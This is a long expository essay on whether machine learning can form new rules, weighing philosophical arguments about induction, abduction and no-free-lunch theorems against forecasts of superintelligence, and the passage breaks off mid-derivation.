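# Whether machine learning can form new rules, and what follows for forecasts of superintelligence

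## What it means for a machine to form a new rule

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program's behaviour comes from data instead of instructions written by a programmer. Some critics hold that such a program can only extend the patterns in its data. On their view, it does well while the future resembles the past, fails when the rules are uncertain or change, and never produces a rule of its own. They conclude that it cannot improve itself into something far more intelligent than people. Machine learning researchers reply that their programs routinely derive rules from data.

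Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that makes their successors more capable. A rapid takeoff means going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in months or a few years.

The critics make different claims. Neumann (2023), in *AI and the Structure of Reasoning*, accepts that today's AI could rewrite its own code and get better at it, but expects only small steps, because the big jumps take a kind of thinking he calls "Invention". The legal scholar Frank Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, is more concerned with change. He expects superintelligence to bring faster calculation, fewer errors and wider expertise, "but without paradigmatic transformation". Neither of them thinks that machines learn no rules at all, so much depends on what counts as a rule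 and what counts as new.

In the broad sense relevant to this dispute, a rule is a general statement or procedure that says what will happen, or what to do, in cases nobody has seen yet. It need not be in words. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A trained network that gives answers for new inputs contains a rule in this sense, even if nobody can work out from the weights what the rule is.

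### Deduction, induction and abduction

Suppose someone drops a ball from a high tower and there is no air resistance. A physics student knows the rule d = 4.9t², where d is the distance fallen in metres and t is the time in seconds, so she can work out that the ball falls 19.6 metres in two seconds. This is deduction, which means working out what must be true if the given facts and rules are true.

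Without the rule, the student could use a stopwatch and a tape measure to find that the ball falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two and 44.1 in three, and infer that d = 4.9t² holds at every other time as well. This is induction, which goes from particular cases to a general rule or a prediction. Induction can fail, and Neumann gives the old example of a turkey that has seen the sun rise every day of its life and expects to see it rise again on Thanksgiving morning.

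The formula still doesn't explain why the ball falls. Someone who proposes that the Earth pulls on it with a steady force has made an abduction, a hypothesis that would explain the observation. Philosophers use the word in two senses, which Igor Douven distinguishes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). In the older sense, abduction is coming up with hypotheses. The logician Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term for this step and, according to the encyclopedia's *Peirce on Abduction*, held that it alone introduces new ideas. Most philosophers today use the word to mean judging which hypothesis best explains the evidence. A program could be good at ranking explanations it is given but very bad at coming up with its own.

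Induction and abduction are also harder to separate than the ball example suggests. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, may conclude that all elephants are grey from the count alone, or because that would best explain why every one they saw was grey. For Douven, the difference is that abduction appeals to explanation, while induction relies only on frequencies. Some philosophers treat induction as a special type of abduction.

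### How a learner gets a rule from data

A learning program does something close to what the student did with the tape measure. Suppose its measurements are slightly off: 5.0, 19.5 and 44.2 metres after one, two and three seconds.

It starts with a hypothesis space, the set of all rules that it is able to represent. Let this be every rule of the form d = kt², one for each value of k. It also needs a loss, a number for how badly a rule fits the data. A common choice is to take the gap between prediction and measurement in each case, square it, and add up the squares:

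L(k) = (5.0 − k)² + (19.5 − 4k)² + (44.2 − 9k)²

Training is the search for the rule with the lowest loss. In this example, a line of algebra finds that rule, with k ≈ 4.91. A neural network may have billions of weights instead of one k, so the training program works in small steps. It computes which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats.

A low loss is not enough, though. If the hypothesis space contains every curve of the form d = a + bt + ct², then d = 0.7 − 0.8t + 5.1t² passes through all three measurements exactly, with a loss of zero, even though it puts the ball 0.7 metres down at the moment of release. If the space also allows a t³ term, infinitely many curves fit perfectly. One of them predicts that the ball falls about 1,007 metres in ten seconds, while the simple rule predicts 491. The measurements give no reason to prefer one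 of these curves over another, because all of them fit exactly.

Every learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. The narrow hypothesis space is one such bias, since it excludes the odd curves. A preference for simple rules or small weights is another. The step-by-step search also adds bias by reaching certain rules before others.

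Generalisation is success on cases outside the training data. Researchers usually measure it by holding back part of the data and testing the trained program on it. This test shows when a program has merely memorised its examples. It is much weaker evidence of how the program will perform after the world changes, because the held-back cases normally come from the same source as the training data.

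Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, add to this basic scheme in stages. In pretraining, a network reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next piece of it. The loss is low when the network gave a high probability to the piece that came next. The model learns most of its regularities in this stage, from grammar to physics, and they give it a strong inductive bias for anything it is given later.

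In-context learning happens after training, when someone uses the model. If a user lists the pairs 2 and 5, 3 and 7, and 10 and 21, then asks what goes with 6, the model may well answer 13, having picked up the rule "double it and add one". The model's weights don't change, and the rule is lost when the prompt is removed. A model can therefore start following a rule from examples in a prompt without further training, but this doesn't show whether it built the rule or selected one it had already learned in pretraining.

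In reinforcement learning, a model acts, something scores the result, and the training program makes the actions that earned reward more likely. Because the data come from the model's own attempts, it can arrive at procedures that nobody demonstrated. The attempts are easy to score when there is a verifier, meaning a program, proof checker or experiment that can test whether a proposed answer works. Otherwise, the reward has to come from human opinion or another model.

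### The 2-4-6 task

A learner that acts also decides, in part, which evidence it will see. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this choice in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by making up further triples. After each triple, he told them whether it conformed. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

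Most people think of a narrower rule. The table shows what the right rule and three of the wrong rules that Wason's students announced most often each predict for five possible tests.

| Test | Consecutive even numbers | Increasing by two | Increasing in equal steps | Any increasing numbers (true rule) | Rules that the answer eliminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | fits | fits | fits | fits | none |
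| 7, 9, 11 | does not fit | fits | fits | fits | consecutive even |
| 1, 5, 9 | does not fit | does not fit | fits | fits | consecutive even; by two |
| 3, 4, 20 | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit | fits | all three wrong rules |
| 6, 4, 2 | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit | none |

All four rules fit 2, 4, 6. A student who believes the rule is "increasing by two" can try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 and get a "yes" each time without learning anything, because the true rule gives the same answer. The "no" for 6, 4, 2 in the last row doesn't help either, though it may feel like a serious test, because every rule in the table gives that answer. To tell the rules apart, the student has to try a triple on which they disagree, which means one that could show the student's own rule to be wrong.

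Six of the 29 students got the rule with their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong one first, and one announced nothing. Wason compared each triple with the reasons the student had written down. The six averaged 1.79 triples that conflicted with their reasons for every one that agreed, while the 22 averaged 0.24. The six also tried more triples before their first announcement, an average of eight compared with fewer than four for the 22, so patience may explain some of their success.

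Psychologists came to call the students' habit confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought the name misleading and preferred "positive test strategy", which means testing cases that should fit one's guess. Such tests can refute a guess that is too broad. If Wason's rule had been "increasing even numbers", a student who guessed "any increasing numbers" and tried 1, 2, 3 would have found the error at once. But when every case that fits the guess also fits the true rule, as usually happened with Wason's students, only testing a case that doesn't fit the guess can refute it.

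Researchers have since given the task to language models. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on number rules, with up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. Under the plain instructions, success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Prompts that psychologists designed to make people consider opposites or alternatives raised the average from 42% to 56% among the models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with categories, partly because models have very likely read about the 2, 4, 6 task. A game might open with three obscure vertebrates when the hidden rule is "animals". The best of the twelve models tested, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games, and the worst solved 12%. Models that mostly tried to confirm their guesses tended to do worse.

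However, test choice cannot fully explain how often the models succeed. When Jhaveri and colleagues turned on written-out reasoning in the Qwen3 models, the models succeeded more often even though they tried to refute their guesses less often. Newer models have also replaced the ones in both studies, so the percentages describe the models tested and are not an upper limit on what later models can do.

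### Uncertain, changed and novel rules

An uncertain rule is fixed, but the learner does not know it or sees it only through noise. Wason's rule was uncertain in this sense, as is the law behind the falling ball for someone with an unreliable stopwatch. Machine learning routinely deals with such rules, and more data or better tests usually help.

A changed rule differs from the one in force when the learner was trained. Fagan imagines that Ke Jie, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, changes the game so that players can capture pieces only at the edges of the board. Fagan writes that Ke would then win easily until the program has retrained. Fagan takes the principle from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who held that learning requires a regularity the machine can pick up and a context that stays similar enough for the regularity to repeat. The van der Schaar Lab,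 a machine learning research group, likewise warns that outside games the rules can shift with regulation, technology or fashion after a system is in use. The lab proposes rethinking machine learning for such settings.

Whether a rule has changed can depend on how generally we state it. A dropped ball falls according to d = 4.9t² on Earth and d = 0.81t² on the Moon. A learner that has only the Earth formula needs a new rule for the Moon, while one that has Newton's law of gravitation can keep the same rule and needs only the Moon's mass and radius as new inputs.

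A novel rule is one that the learner did not have before and must produce itself. The three problems can occur separately. In Fagan's example, AlphaGo faces a changed rule, but the new rule came from Ke Jie, so the program would only have to adapt to it. A mathematician, by contrast, can produce a novel rule about whole numbers even though the numbers have not changed. Evidence that a system copes badly with change is therefore not by itself evidence that it cannot produce anything new.

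### Four degrees of novelty

Some new rules require more change in the learner than others. In the least demanding case, the learner already knows the form of the rule, and only has to find a number to get a rule that is new to it. For example, it may know that the distance an object falls is d = kt², and find that k is 4.9 on Earth or 0.81 on the Moon.

Composing a rule from known parts is more demanding. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an eighth planet was pulling on it, and observers soon found Neptune. Planets and gravitation were both familiar, and combining them in a new way gave a new rule for the motion of Uranus. The hidden rules in Wason's task are also composed this way, since every student already knew the concepts "even", "increasing" and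 "equal steps".

The next degree is adding a new concept. J. J. Thomson's experiments with cathode rays, the beams inside an evacuated glass tube, led him to conclude that the rays were negative charges carried by particles of matter. Physicists now call these particles electrons, and the new concept let them state laws they could not state before. The boundary between this degree and composition is not sharp, though. Thomson described electrons with the old words "charge" and "particle", so a strict reader could classify his discovery as composition.

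The last degree is changing the framework in which people state and judge rules. Einstein's special relativity makes the same predictions as a rival theory by Hendrik Lorentz, who kept the ether, a medium thought to fill space. A loss that measures only the fit to observations would be the same for both theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most arguments for preferring Einstein's theory rest on the fact that it doesn't need the ether. Accepting Einstein's theory meant giving up the idea that two events are simultaneous for everyone, along with the terms in which physicists had stated their laws of motion.

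The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a better-known set of distinctions in her book *The Creative Mind* and later work. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity means finding something that an accepted style or way of thinking already allowed, as when a composer writes a new fugue. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. One of her examples is Arnold Schoenberg's decision to compose without a musical key.

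Boden's types and the four degrees match only roughly. Fitting a number is a very modest kind of exploration. Composition is combinational, and also exploratory when the ways of combining are fixed in advance. A change of framework is transformational. A new concept is harder to classify, because it is exploratory if the learner could have built it out of what it already had and transformational if not. Deciding which it is for a given machine requires knowing what the machine's hypothesis space contained at the start.

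Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A student who independently works out Galileo's law of falling bodies has had only the first kind of idea. The same is true of a program that recovers a known law from data, if the law was not in its training text.

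## The argument from kinds of inference, and the replies to it

Some critics argue from the kind of reasoning AI uses, without examining any particular machine. They say that today's AI works by induction and that new ideas come from a different kind of reasoning, so more data and faster computers will never enable it to produce them. Neumann's essay *AI and the Structure of Reasoning* gives the most explicit version of this argument.

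### Neumann's argument step by step

Neumann divides the history of AI into two periods. From the 1950s to the 1970s, most programs were deductive, meaning they applied rules people had written to facts people had supplied. Since the 1990s, most have been inductive, meaning they get their rules from data. He then asks why anyone should trust either kind of reasoning. His argument has the following numbered steps.

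1. Deduction cannot justify induction. This is David Hume's famous problem: no number of past sunrises logically guarantees another one.
2. Induction cannot justify itself. "It has always worked so far" is a good reason only for someone who already trusts induction.
3. People are right to rely on induction all the same, so they must have a wider kind of reasoning that supports it. Neumann calls it Invention.
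4. A system that has only one kind of reasoning cannot come up with a wider kind.
5. Today's AI has only induction.
6. Today's AI therefore cannot come up with Invention, and can improve itself only in small steps.

Neumann sees the same pattern one level down, between induction and deduction. In a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895, Achilles cannot argue the Tortoise into accepting the rules of deduction, because any argument would rely on those rules. Neumann guesses that people trust deduction because it has kept giving true results, which is an inductive reason. Induction therefore supports deduction, just as Invention supports induction. Each level is more general than the one below it and gives less assurance of truth.

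In a postscript, Neumann says that Invention probably includes inference to the best explanation, or abduction in its modern sense. In a December 2023 edit, he explains how this could support induction. The best explanation of a regular series of observations is often an unchanging mechanism, which will go on producing them. Invention also takes a willingness to try ideas that may be wrong, and aims that the thinker can revise or drop. Neumann doesn't rule out that a future machine could have all of this. His claim is about the present technology, which he expects to level off as earlier technologies did.

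### Justifying a method and using it

The first two steps are standard philosophy. An essay in Glass Bead presents Hume's problem as a dilemma. An inference can guarantee a true conclusion from true premises, or it can add something that the premises did not contain, but no inference does both. Appealing to probabilities doesn't help, because we would still need a reason to think that past frequencies will continue. The problem is about justification, so it makes no difference how anyone came to hold the belief.

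The step to a wider kind of reasoning is much weaker. Neumann admits that inference to the best explanation can't justify itself either. He borrows a joke about people who practise inference to the worst explanation. Most of their explanations fail, and the worst explanation of this is that their method is reliable, so their method supports itself too. If induction's lack of justification shows that something wider lies behind it, the same must be true of Invention, and so on. Neumann leaves that extension to others. But if people can reasonably rely on Invention with nothing behind it, they can rely on induction the same way, and step 3 gives no reason to think that Invention exists. Hume thought that people expect the next sunrise out of habit. People do come up with explanations, but we know this from the history of science, not from the problem of induction.

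Step 4, which says that a system with one kind of reasoning cannot come up with a wider kind, has a different fault. Hume showed that no deductive argument proves induction reliable. He did not show that a deductive system cannot run an inductive procedure, and computers do this all the time. Take the falling ball again, with measurements of 5.0, 19.5 and 44.2 metres after one, two and three seconds. The rule d = kt² has its lowest loss when

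k = (1 × 5.0 + 4 × 19.5 + 9 × 44.2) / (1² + 4² + 9²) = 480.8 / 98 ≈ 4.91

Every multiplication and addition here follows from the rules of arithmetic as strictly as a step in a proof. But the result is a rule about times when nobody measured anything, and it could be false. The computer has carried out an induction using only deductive steps, without anyone first solving Hume's problem of induction.

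The kind of step a machine takes therefore doesn't show what kind of inference the whole procedure makes. The fact that a network runs on statistics doesn't show that it can't propose a good explanation. This argument doesn't prove that any machine can invent, and finding out whether a network can propose good explanations requires looking at what it proposes.

A deductive system could in principle have come up with induction without a programmer to supply the method. A program can mechanically list every possible program up to a given length, and a long enough list will include one that fits k to measurements. Another program can test each entry on held-back data and keep whichever predicts best. The searching and testing would take absurdly long, but logic doesn't forbid it. Neumann's historical evidence is that deductive AI never turned itself into inductive AI. However, the early programs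 he lists proved theorems, played games, translated Russian and held simple conversations, and their designers had not built them to look for learning methods.

Neumann also concedes that if people turn out to be unable to design Invention, he expects it to arise the way human intelligence did, through the trial and error of evolution. This is hard to reconcile with step 4, because evolution doesn't reason. If it produced the widest kind of reasoning there is, then a process can produce a kind of reasoning that it doesn't have. Whether machines can do the same would then depend on how much trial and error they can carry out and how well they can tell good results from bad ones.

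### Popper, Deutsch and the inductive machine

The philosopher Karl Popper would have rejected the argument at step 3, because he thought that science does without induction and so doesn't need to justify it. In his view, scientists guess at a theory, work out what it predicts, and try to show that it is wrong. Vaden Masrani's *An exchange with Bruce Nielson* (updated 2023) explains the logic with swans. "All swans are white" entails that each swan we look at will be white, but no list of white swans, however long, entails that all swans are white. A single black swan, though, would show that the statement is false. Observations can therefore refute a law but never prove one.

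Popper thought it didn't matter where a guess came from. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science and society*, mention hunches and creative impulses as acceptable sources. If any source is acceptable, Popper's theory gives no reason to exclude a machine.

The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, wants a guess to be an explanation as well as to survive testing. An explanation accounts for what we see in terms of things we don't see, and is hard to alter without spoiling it. He believes machines could produce explanations in principle. But nobody knows how people do it, and in 2012 he compared building AI without that knowledge to "expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough". Velthoven and Marcus apply Deutsch's standard to current AI, which they think can support science as a calculator does but can't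 advance it by itself, because it doesn't explain why one theory is better than another.

Deutsch's comparison assumes that we have to understand something before we can build it, which has not always been true in machine learning. Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, point out that nobody knows how to write a really good face recognition program by hand, yet deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) can produce one. Explanation may be different from face recognition, but Deutsch would need to show why.

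Nielson and Elton also discuss a puzzle for Popper's followers. Popper claimed that induction is a myth, yet machine learning works, and people describe it as induction. Nielson and Elton answer that "induction" has two meanings. One is reasoning from particular cases to a universal law with some guarantee of truth, which doesn't exist. The other is statistical induction, which does exist but gives useful rules of thumb that hold only where the sample came from. For example, a careful sample of European swans in the sixteenth century would have been 100% white, but the rule that swans are white would have failed in Australia, where some were black.

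Nielson and Elton's main aim, by Nielson's account, was to introduce computer scientists to the ideas of the psychologist Donald Campbell, who claimed that all growth of knowledge comes from producing variants and keeping the better ones. They argue that training a neural network is a form of this guessing and testing, with variation and selection in two loops. In the inner loop, the program repeatedly takes small steps towards a lower loss. In the slower outer loop, someone tries different settings for the whole process and keeps those that work.

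If they are right, then step 5 of Neumann's argument is false, because today's AI already does what Popper thought scientists do. But the resemblance is loose, because a training program computes a promising direction before it moves, unlike a bold guess that may turn out to be completely wrong. Nielson and Elton avoid this objection by counting any way of producing variants, random or not. They also supply a good counterexample to Campbell. A program can fit a straight line to data by many small steps, or it can solve the "normal equations", which give the answer at once without trying any variants. Similarly, in the ball example, the formula above gives k ≈ 4.91 directly, and a step-by-step search would reach the same value. So trial and error isn't what makes the result a new rule. Nielson and Elton suggest that the advantage of trial and error may be practical, because the exact method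 requires too much computation for large problems.

Masrani objects that Nielson and Elton's scheme is too vague to explain anything. Its first instruction is "start with a problem", which nobody can program. The scheme is also so broad that it covers naive Bayes, a simple classifier which they treat as an exception, because that program can be described as trying each possible label and keeping the best. Since they define knowledge creation as the improvement of variants, the claim that AI creates knowledge becomes true by definition. Elton accepted the criticisms. Nielson replied that he had been testing Campbell's theory and thought he had refuted it.

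Masrani is right that calling training "conjecture and refutation" doesn't show that it produces anything new. But calling it "induction" doesn't rule that out, because both terms describe how a rule was found, not which rules a program can find.

Popper, whom Masrani quotes at length, believed that an "inductive machine" was possible. He imagined steel balls and balls of another metal, in various colours, rolling out of a pipe one per second. The builder of this small world decides on its laws, for example that steel balls always come in threes. A machine with a metal detector, a colour detector and counters could form hypotheses about the balls, test them and discover the law. But the builder has to adjust the machine in advance to the kind of law that the world contains, though not to the law itself. And the machine can't use induction to find out whether induction will work in its world.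 Masrani concludes that machine learning succeeds because people choose datasets that suit it.

In the language of machine learning, Popper's builder supplies the hypothesis space. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, turns this into an objection to language models. Take a model with a fixed design, a fixed vocabulary and a fixed maximum length of prompt. Each setting θ of its weights gives one way, p_θ, of assigning probabilities to the next piece of text. The hypothesis space is the set of all of them:

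H = { p_θ : θ is a possible setting of the weights }

Pretraining and all later training change θ. They select a different member of H but never add one. If every member of H makes a particular error, no amount of training will correct it.

This is true, but it matters only if H is too small. Thomas compares language models to a pocket calculator, which on one way of describing it has a hypothesis space with a single member. A large network's space is enormous, and a theory that nobody has thought of yet could be somewhere in it. A human brain also has a limited number of cells and connections, so there is a limit to what it can represent, and this has not stopped people from inventing physics. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor did argue that even people can't learn a concept they couldn't already represent.)

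Thomas also accepts that the space changes when someone alters the model's design or adds an external memory. He counts such changes as outside engineering, which is fair for a single model. It is less convincing as an objection to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems engineer their successors. One can't conclude from the fixed space that this is impossible without already assuming that AI systems can't do that engineering.

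### Whether a program can do abduction

Peirce held that only abduction introduces new ideas, and wrote that induction "does nothing but determine a value". This fits the ball example well, since the program was given d = kt² and only had to find k. Neumann thinks Peirce went too far, and credits deduction with the quadratic formula and induction with Newton's laws. Peirce also held that abduction has its own standard of correctness, which can't be reduced to those of deduction and induction. According to an entry in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, it isn't clear that he had a convincing argument for this.

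In his later writings, Peirce traced abduction to an instinct for guessing right. People would never hit on a good theory if they picked at random from all imaginable theories, so something must steer them towards plausible guesses. In a machine, an inductive bias would do this. The human instinct presumably came from evolution, and a language model could get something comparable from pretraining, although it may not be good enough.

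The computer scientist Erik Larson brought Peirce's distinction into the debate about AI with his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Larson starts from the claim that abduction is everywhere in ordinary life, whereas Neumann relies on Hume's problem. TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, which combines a review of the book with an interview, gives the example of someone who leaves home and sees that the street is wet. Rain seems likely until the person notices that the sun is out and the sidewalk is dry. Then a street-washing tanker comes into view, which explains the wet street.

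A program can do something like this by listing possible explanations and scoring each one. The score is how likely the explanation was beforehand, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The table uses invented numbers, and the evidence is a wet street beside a dry sidewalk.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Probability of the evidence if true | Product | Share of the total |
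|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 4.7% |
| A tanker washed the street | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 94.6% |
| A water pipe burst | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.7% |

Rain starts out four times as likely as the tanker but ends up far less likely. Researchers have built abductive programs for decades. Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) cites examples from 1993 and 1994, including one that treats interpreting language as abduction.

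Larson calls such systems "abduction in name only". He told TechTalks that abductive logic programming, an approach from the 1980s and 1990s, was a variant of deduction, and that Bayesian networks, which use probabilities much as in the table, are variants of induction. He added that combining deduction and induction can't help, because the three kinds of inference are formally distinct and no two can be combined to produce the third.

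If Larson's objection is that the steps inside these programs are deductive or statistical, it fails for the reason already given about the ball. A different kind of inference may still be built from such steps, just as a computer can multiply by adding repeatedly even though multiplication is not addition.

A better objection is that a person wrote the three explanations in the left-hand column of the table, and the program only ranked them. Larson describes abduction as guessing "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities", and the program did no such guessing. It performed abduction in the modern sense of judging explanations, but not in Peirce's sense of coming up with them.

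A program can also generate its own candidates by combining parts, and two of Larson's examples show how much this can achieve. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, another review of his book, retells Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Murders in the Rue Morgue". Two people are savagely killed in a house where the valuables lie untouched, one body is high up the chimney, and witnesses heard a gruff voice speaking what they took to be a foreign language. The detective Dupin realises that the killer was an orangutan. His guess is brilliant, but it combines familiar parts. A program that tried every kind of animal as the killer would include the orangutan, and the strange evidence would give that candidate a high score.

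Larson's other example is Copernicus, who put the Sun instead of the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions. A program that tried each heavenly body in the centre would soon reach the Sun. Scoring the idea would be harder, because at first little data or predictive power supported it. If the program scored theories only by their fit to observations, the new theory would have had little advantage over the old one. Neumann mentions a distinction between the "likeliest" explanation, which has the most evidence behind it, and the "loveliest", which would give the most understanding. Scientists are often drawn to the loveliest. There is no agreed formula for loveliness, although simplicity is probably part of it.

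*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a related argument. Tom Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack a mechanism for abduction. His main example is Einstein's general relativity. One popular account equates creativity with compression, so that the best theory is the one that gives the shortest description of the data. Zahavy argues that this account can't explain discoveries made when data were scarce, as they were for Einstein, because the data then give a program hardly any guidance.

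The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg take this further in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that AI is backward-looking because it learns from past data, while people can hold a belief that the data count against and then make it true. Their main example is powered flight. At the end of the nineteenth century, failed attempts and expert opinion suggested that it was impossible or very far off. The Wright brothers had a causal theory of what flight would take, divided the task into problems such as lift, propulsion and steering, and solved them.

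This is a good argument against any system that always follows the existing evidence. But the Wright brothers used evidence too, and built gliders and a wind tunnel to get the data they needed. A program that can run experiments could also pursue an idea that it rates as unlikely, if the test needs few resources and the reward for being right is large. So Felin and Holweg's contrast seems to be more between learners that can make their own tests and those that can't than between people and machines.

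### The argument from open environments

Larson also warns that success in games is weak evidence of how a system will perform elsewhere. Chess and Go have fixed rules, a clear goal and pieces that both players can see, while a busy street has none of these. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith centre their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) on this kind of openness. They draw the strongest conclusion of any of these critics, that artificial general intelligence (a single system with the full range of human abilities) is mathematically impossible.

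Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who reviewed the book, reconstructs the argument as follows. The human brain is a complex system, whose behaviour depends on its long history and doesn't settle into stable averages. No mathematical model can predict such a system. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which would require a model that can predict it, so nobody can do it. Language and social life are also complex systems, so they provide no stable source of adequate training data.

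Rapaport's main reply is that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody can do this with current mathematics. Computer science has real impossibility proofs, such as Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They say complex systems don't fit any known type of model, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg against the prospect of a mathematical revolution. Rapaport answers that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about the calculus.

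He also denies that a machine needs a perfect model of anything. Every model leaves things out, and a creature that tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. People get by with partial models, so it isn't clear why a machine couldn't. A self-driving car, for instance, would be worth having if it caused fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if nobody could prove it safe.

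These replies defeat the claim of impossibility. Rapaport himself was not enthusiastic about language models, and wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT only appears to understand. He thought that statistical learning might have to be combined with hand-written common-sense knowledge. The point about training data also still holds in a weaker form. If the world keeps changing, a machine will keep encountering cases that its data did not cover, and it will make mistakes. Researchers can measure how many mistakes it makes and how quickly it recovers from them.

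### Which versions make testable predictions

Some versions of the argument can't be refuted by any evidence. Suppose a critic says that whatever a program does is deduction or induction, because it is a program. If an AI system discovered a new law of physics, the critic could still call the discovery induction. But no prediction about superintelligence follows from this version, because it doesn't rule out any particular achievement.

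Other versions of the argument did make predictions, and those about conversation have turned out badly. Larson held that conversation depends on abduction, and TechTalks lists "holding basic conversations" among the challenges that narrow AI methods don't address. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a network that would respond appropriately in any given conversation. Chatbots built mainly by statistical training now hold conversations with huge numbers of people. If the chatbots don't understand what they are saying, as Rapaport says, then understanding isn't necessary for the performance that the critics said was out of reach. Either these systems do some abduction, or ordinary conversation requires less of it than Larson believed.

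Abduction can also be tested. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) built a test called Elenchos, which asks whether language models can infer the hidden hypothesis behind observed behaviour. Their verdict on the models is negative. This result supports Larson and Zahavy for the models tested, and it is useful because later models can overturn it.

Deutsch's position is less clear. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he denies that anyone can test for general intelligence as they would test software because, in his view, thinking consists mainly of choosing one's own motivations. But he accepted one test in a September 2025 conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate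 Test For True AGI*. Altman asked him about a future model that solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer, and Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. A model could fail this very demanding test and still be good at forming new rules.

Zahavy's example suggests a fairer test. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1905, give it the observations physicists had by 1915, and see whether it proposes anything like general relativity. They would have to keep every later idea out of the training text and avoid hints in the questions. There may be too little text from before 1905 to train a strong model, so a failure would be hard to interpret. But a clear success would refute the claim that language models can't make Einstein's kind of jump.

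## What theorems say about learning rules from data

Critics of machine learning can also cite proofs by philosophers and computer scientists that no learner can find every rule. Most of these proofs hold whatever kind of reasoning the learner uses. How much they matter for AI depends on exactly what each one rules out and whether it limits machines more than people.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's "grue"

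Hume's problem is that neither logic nor past experience can prove that nature is uniform, meaning that unseen cases resemble the seen ones. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out a problem that remains even if we grant that nature is uniform. Call an emerald "grue" if someone first observes it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody observes it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, so the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, and both extend a perfect past regularity. But an emerald that a miner digs up in 2031 would be green under the first rule and blue under the second.

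Which rule looks simpler depends on the language we start with. "Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition includes a date. Goodman answered this objection by defining a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if first observed before 2030 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our word "green" as "grue if first observed before 2030, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

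So data alone never single out one rule, for people or machines. Goodman thought we prefer "green" because we have a long record of using it in successful predictions. His explanation describes a human bias but doesn't prove that the bias is right.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert gave Hume's problem a mathematical form. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains his result with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are 2³ = 8 possible kinds of bowl. A learner is told whether each bowl in a sample is tasty and has to predict whether the others are.

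Suppose it has tasted five. Each of the other three could be tasty (T) or not (N), so there are again 2³ = 8 ways to complete the list. The table shows how a learner that predicts TTT would do.

| True labels of the three untasted bowls | Correct predictions in each case |
|---|---|
| TTT | 3 of 3 |
| TTN, TNT, NTT | 2 of 3 |
| TNN, NTN, NNT | 1 of 3 |
| NNN | 0 of 3 |

Over all eight cases, the learner makes 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct predictions out of 24, or half. Any other set of predictions would also get half right, whatever the first five bowls tasted like, because each remaining bowl is tasty in four of the cases and not tasty in the other four. So a learner that always predicts the opposite of what the evidence suggests does as well on average as any other.

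Wolpert's theorem generalises this. Let S be the training data, A(S) the rule that learner A infers from them, and L the share of unseen cases that this rule gets wrong when the true labelling is f. If every possible f has equal weight, then for every learner

average over f of L(A(S), f) = 1/2

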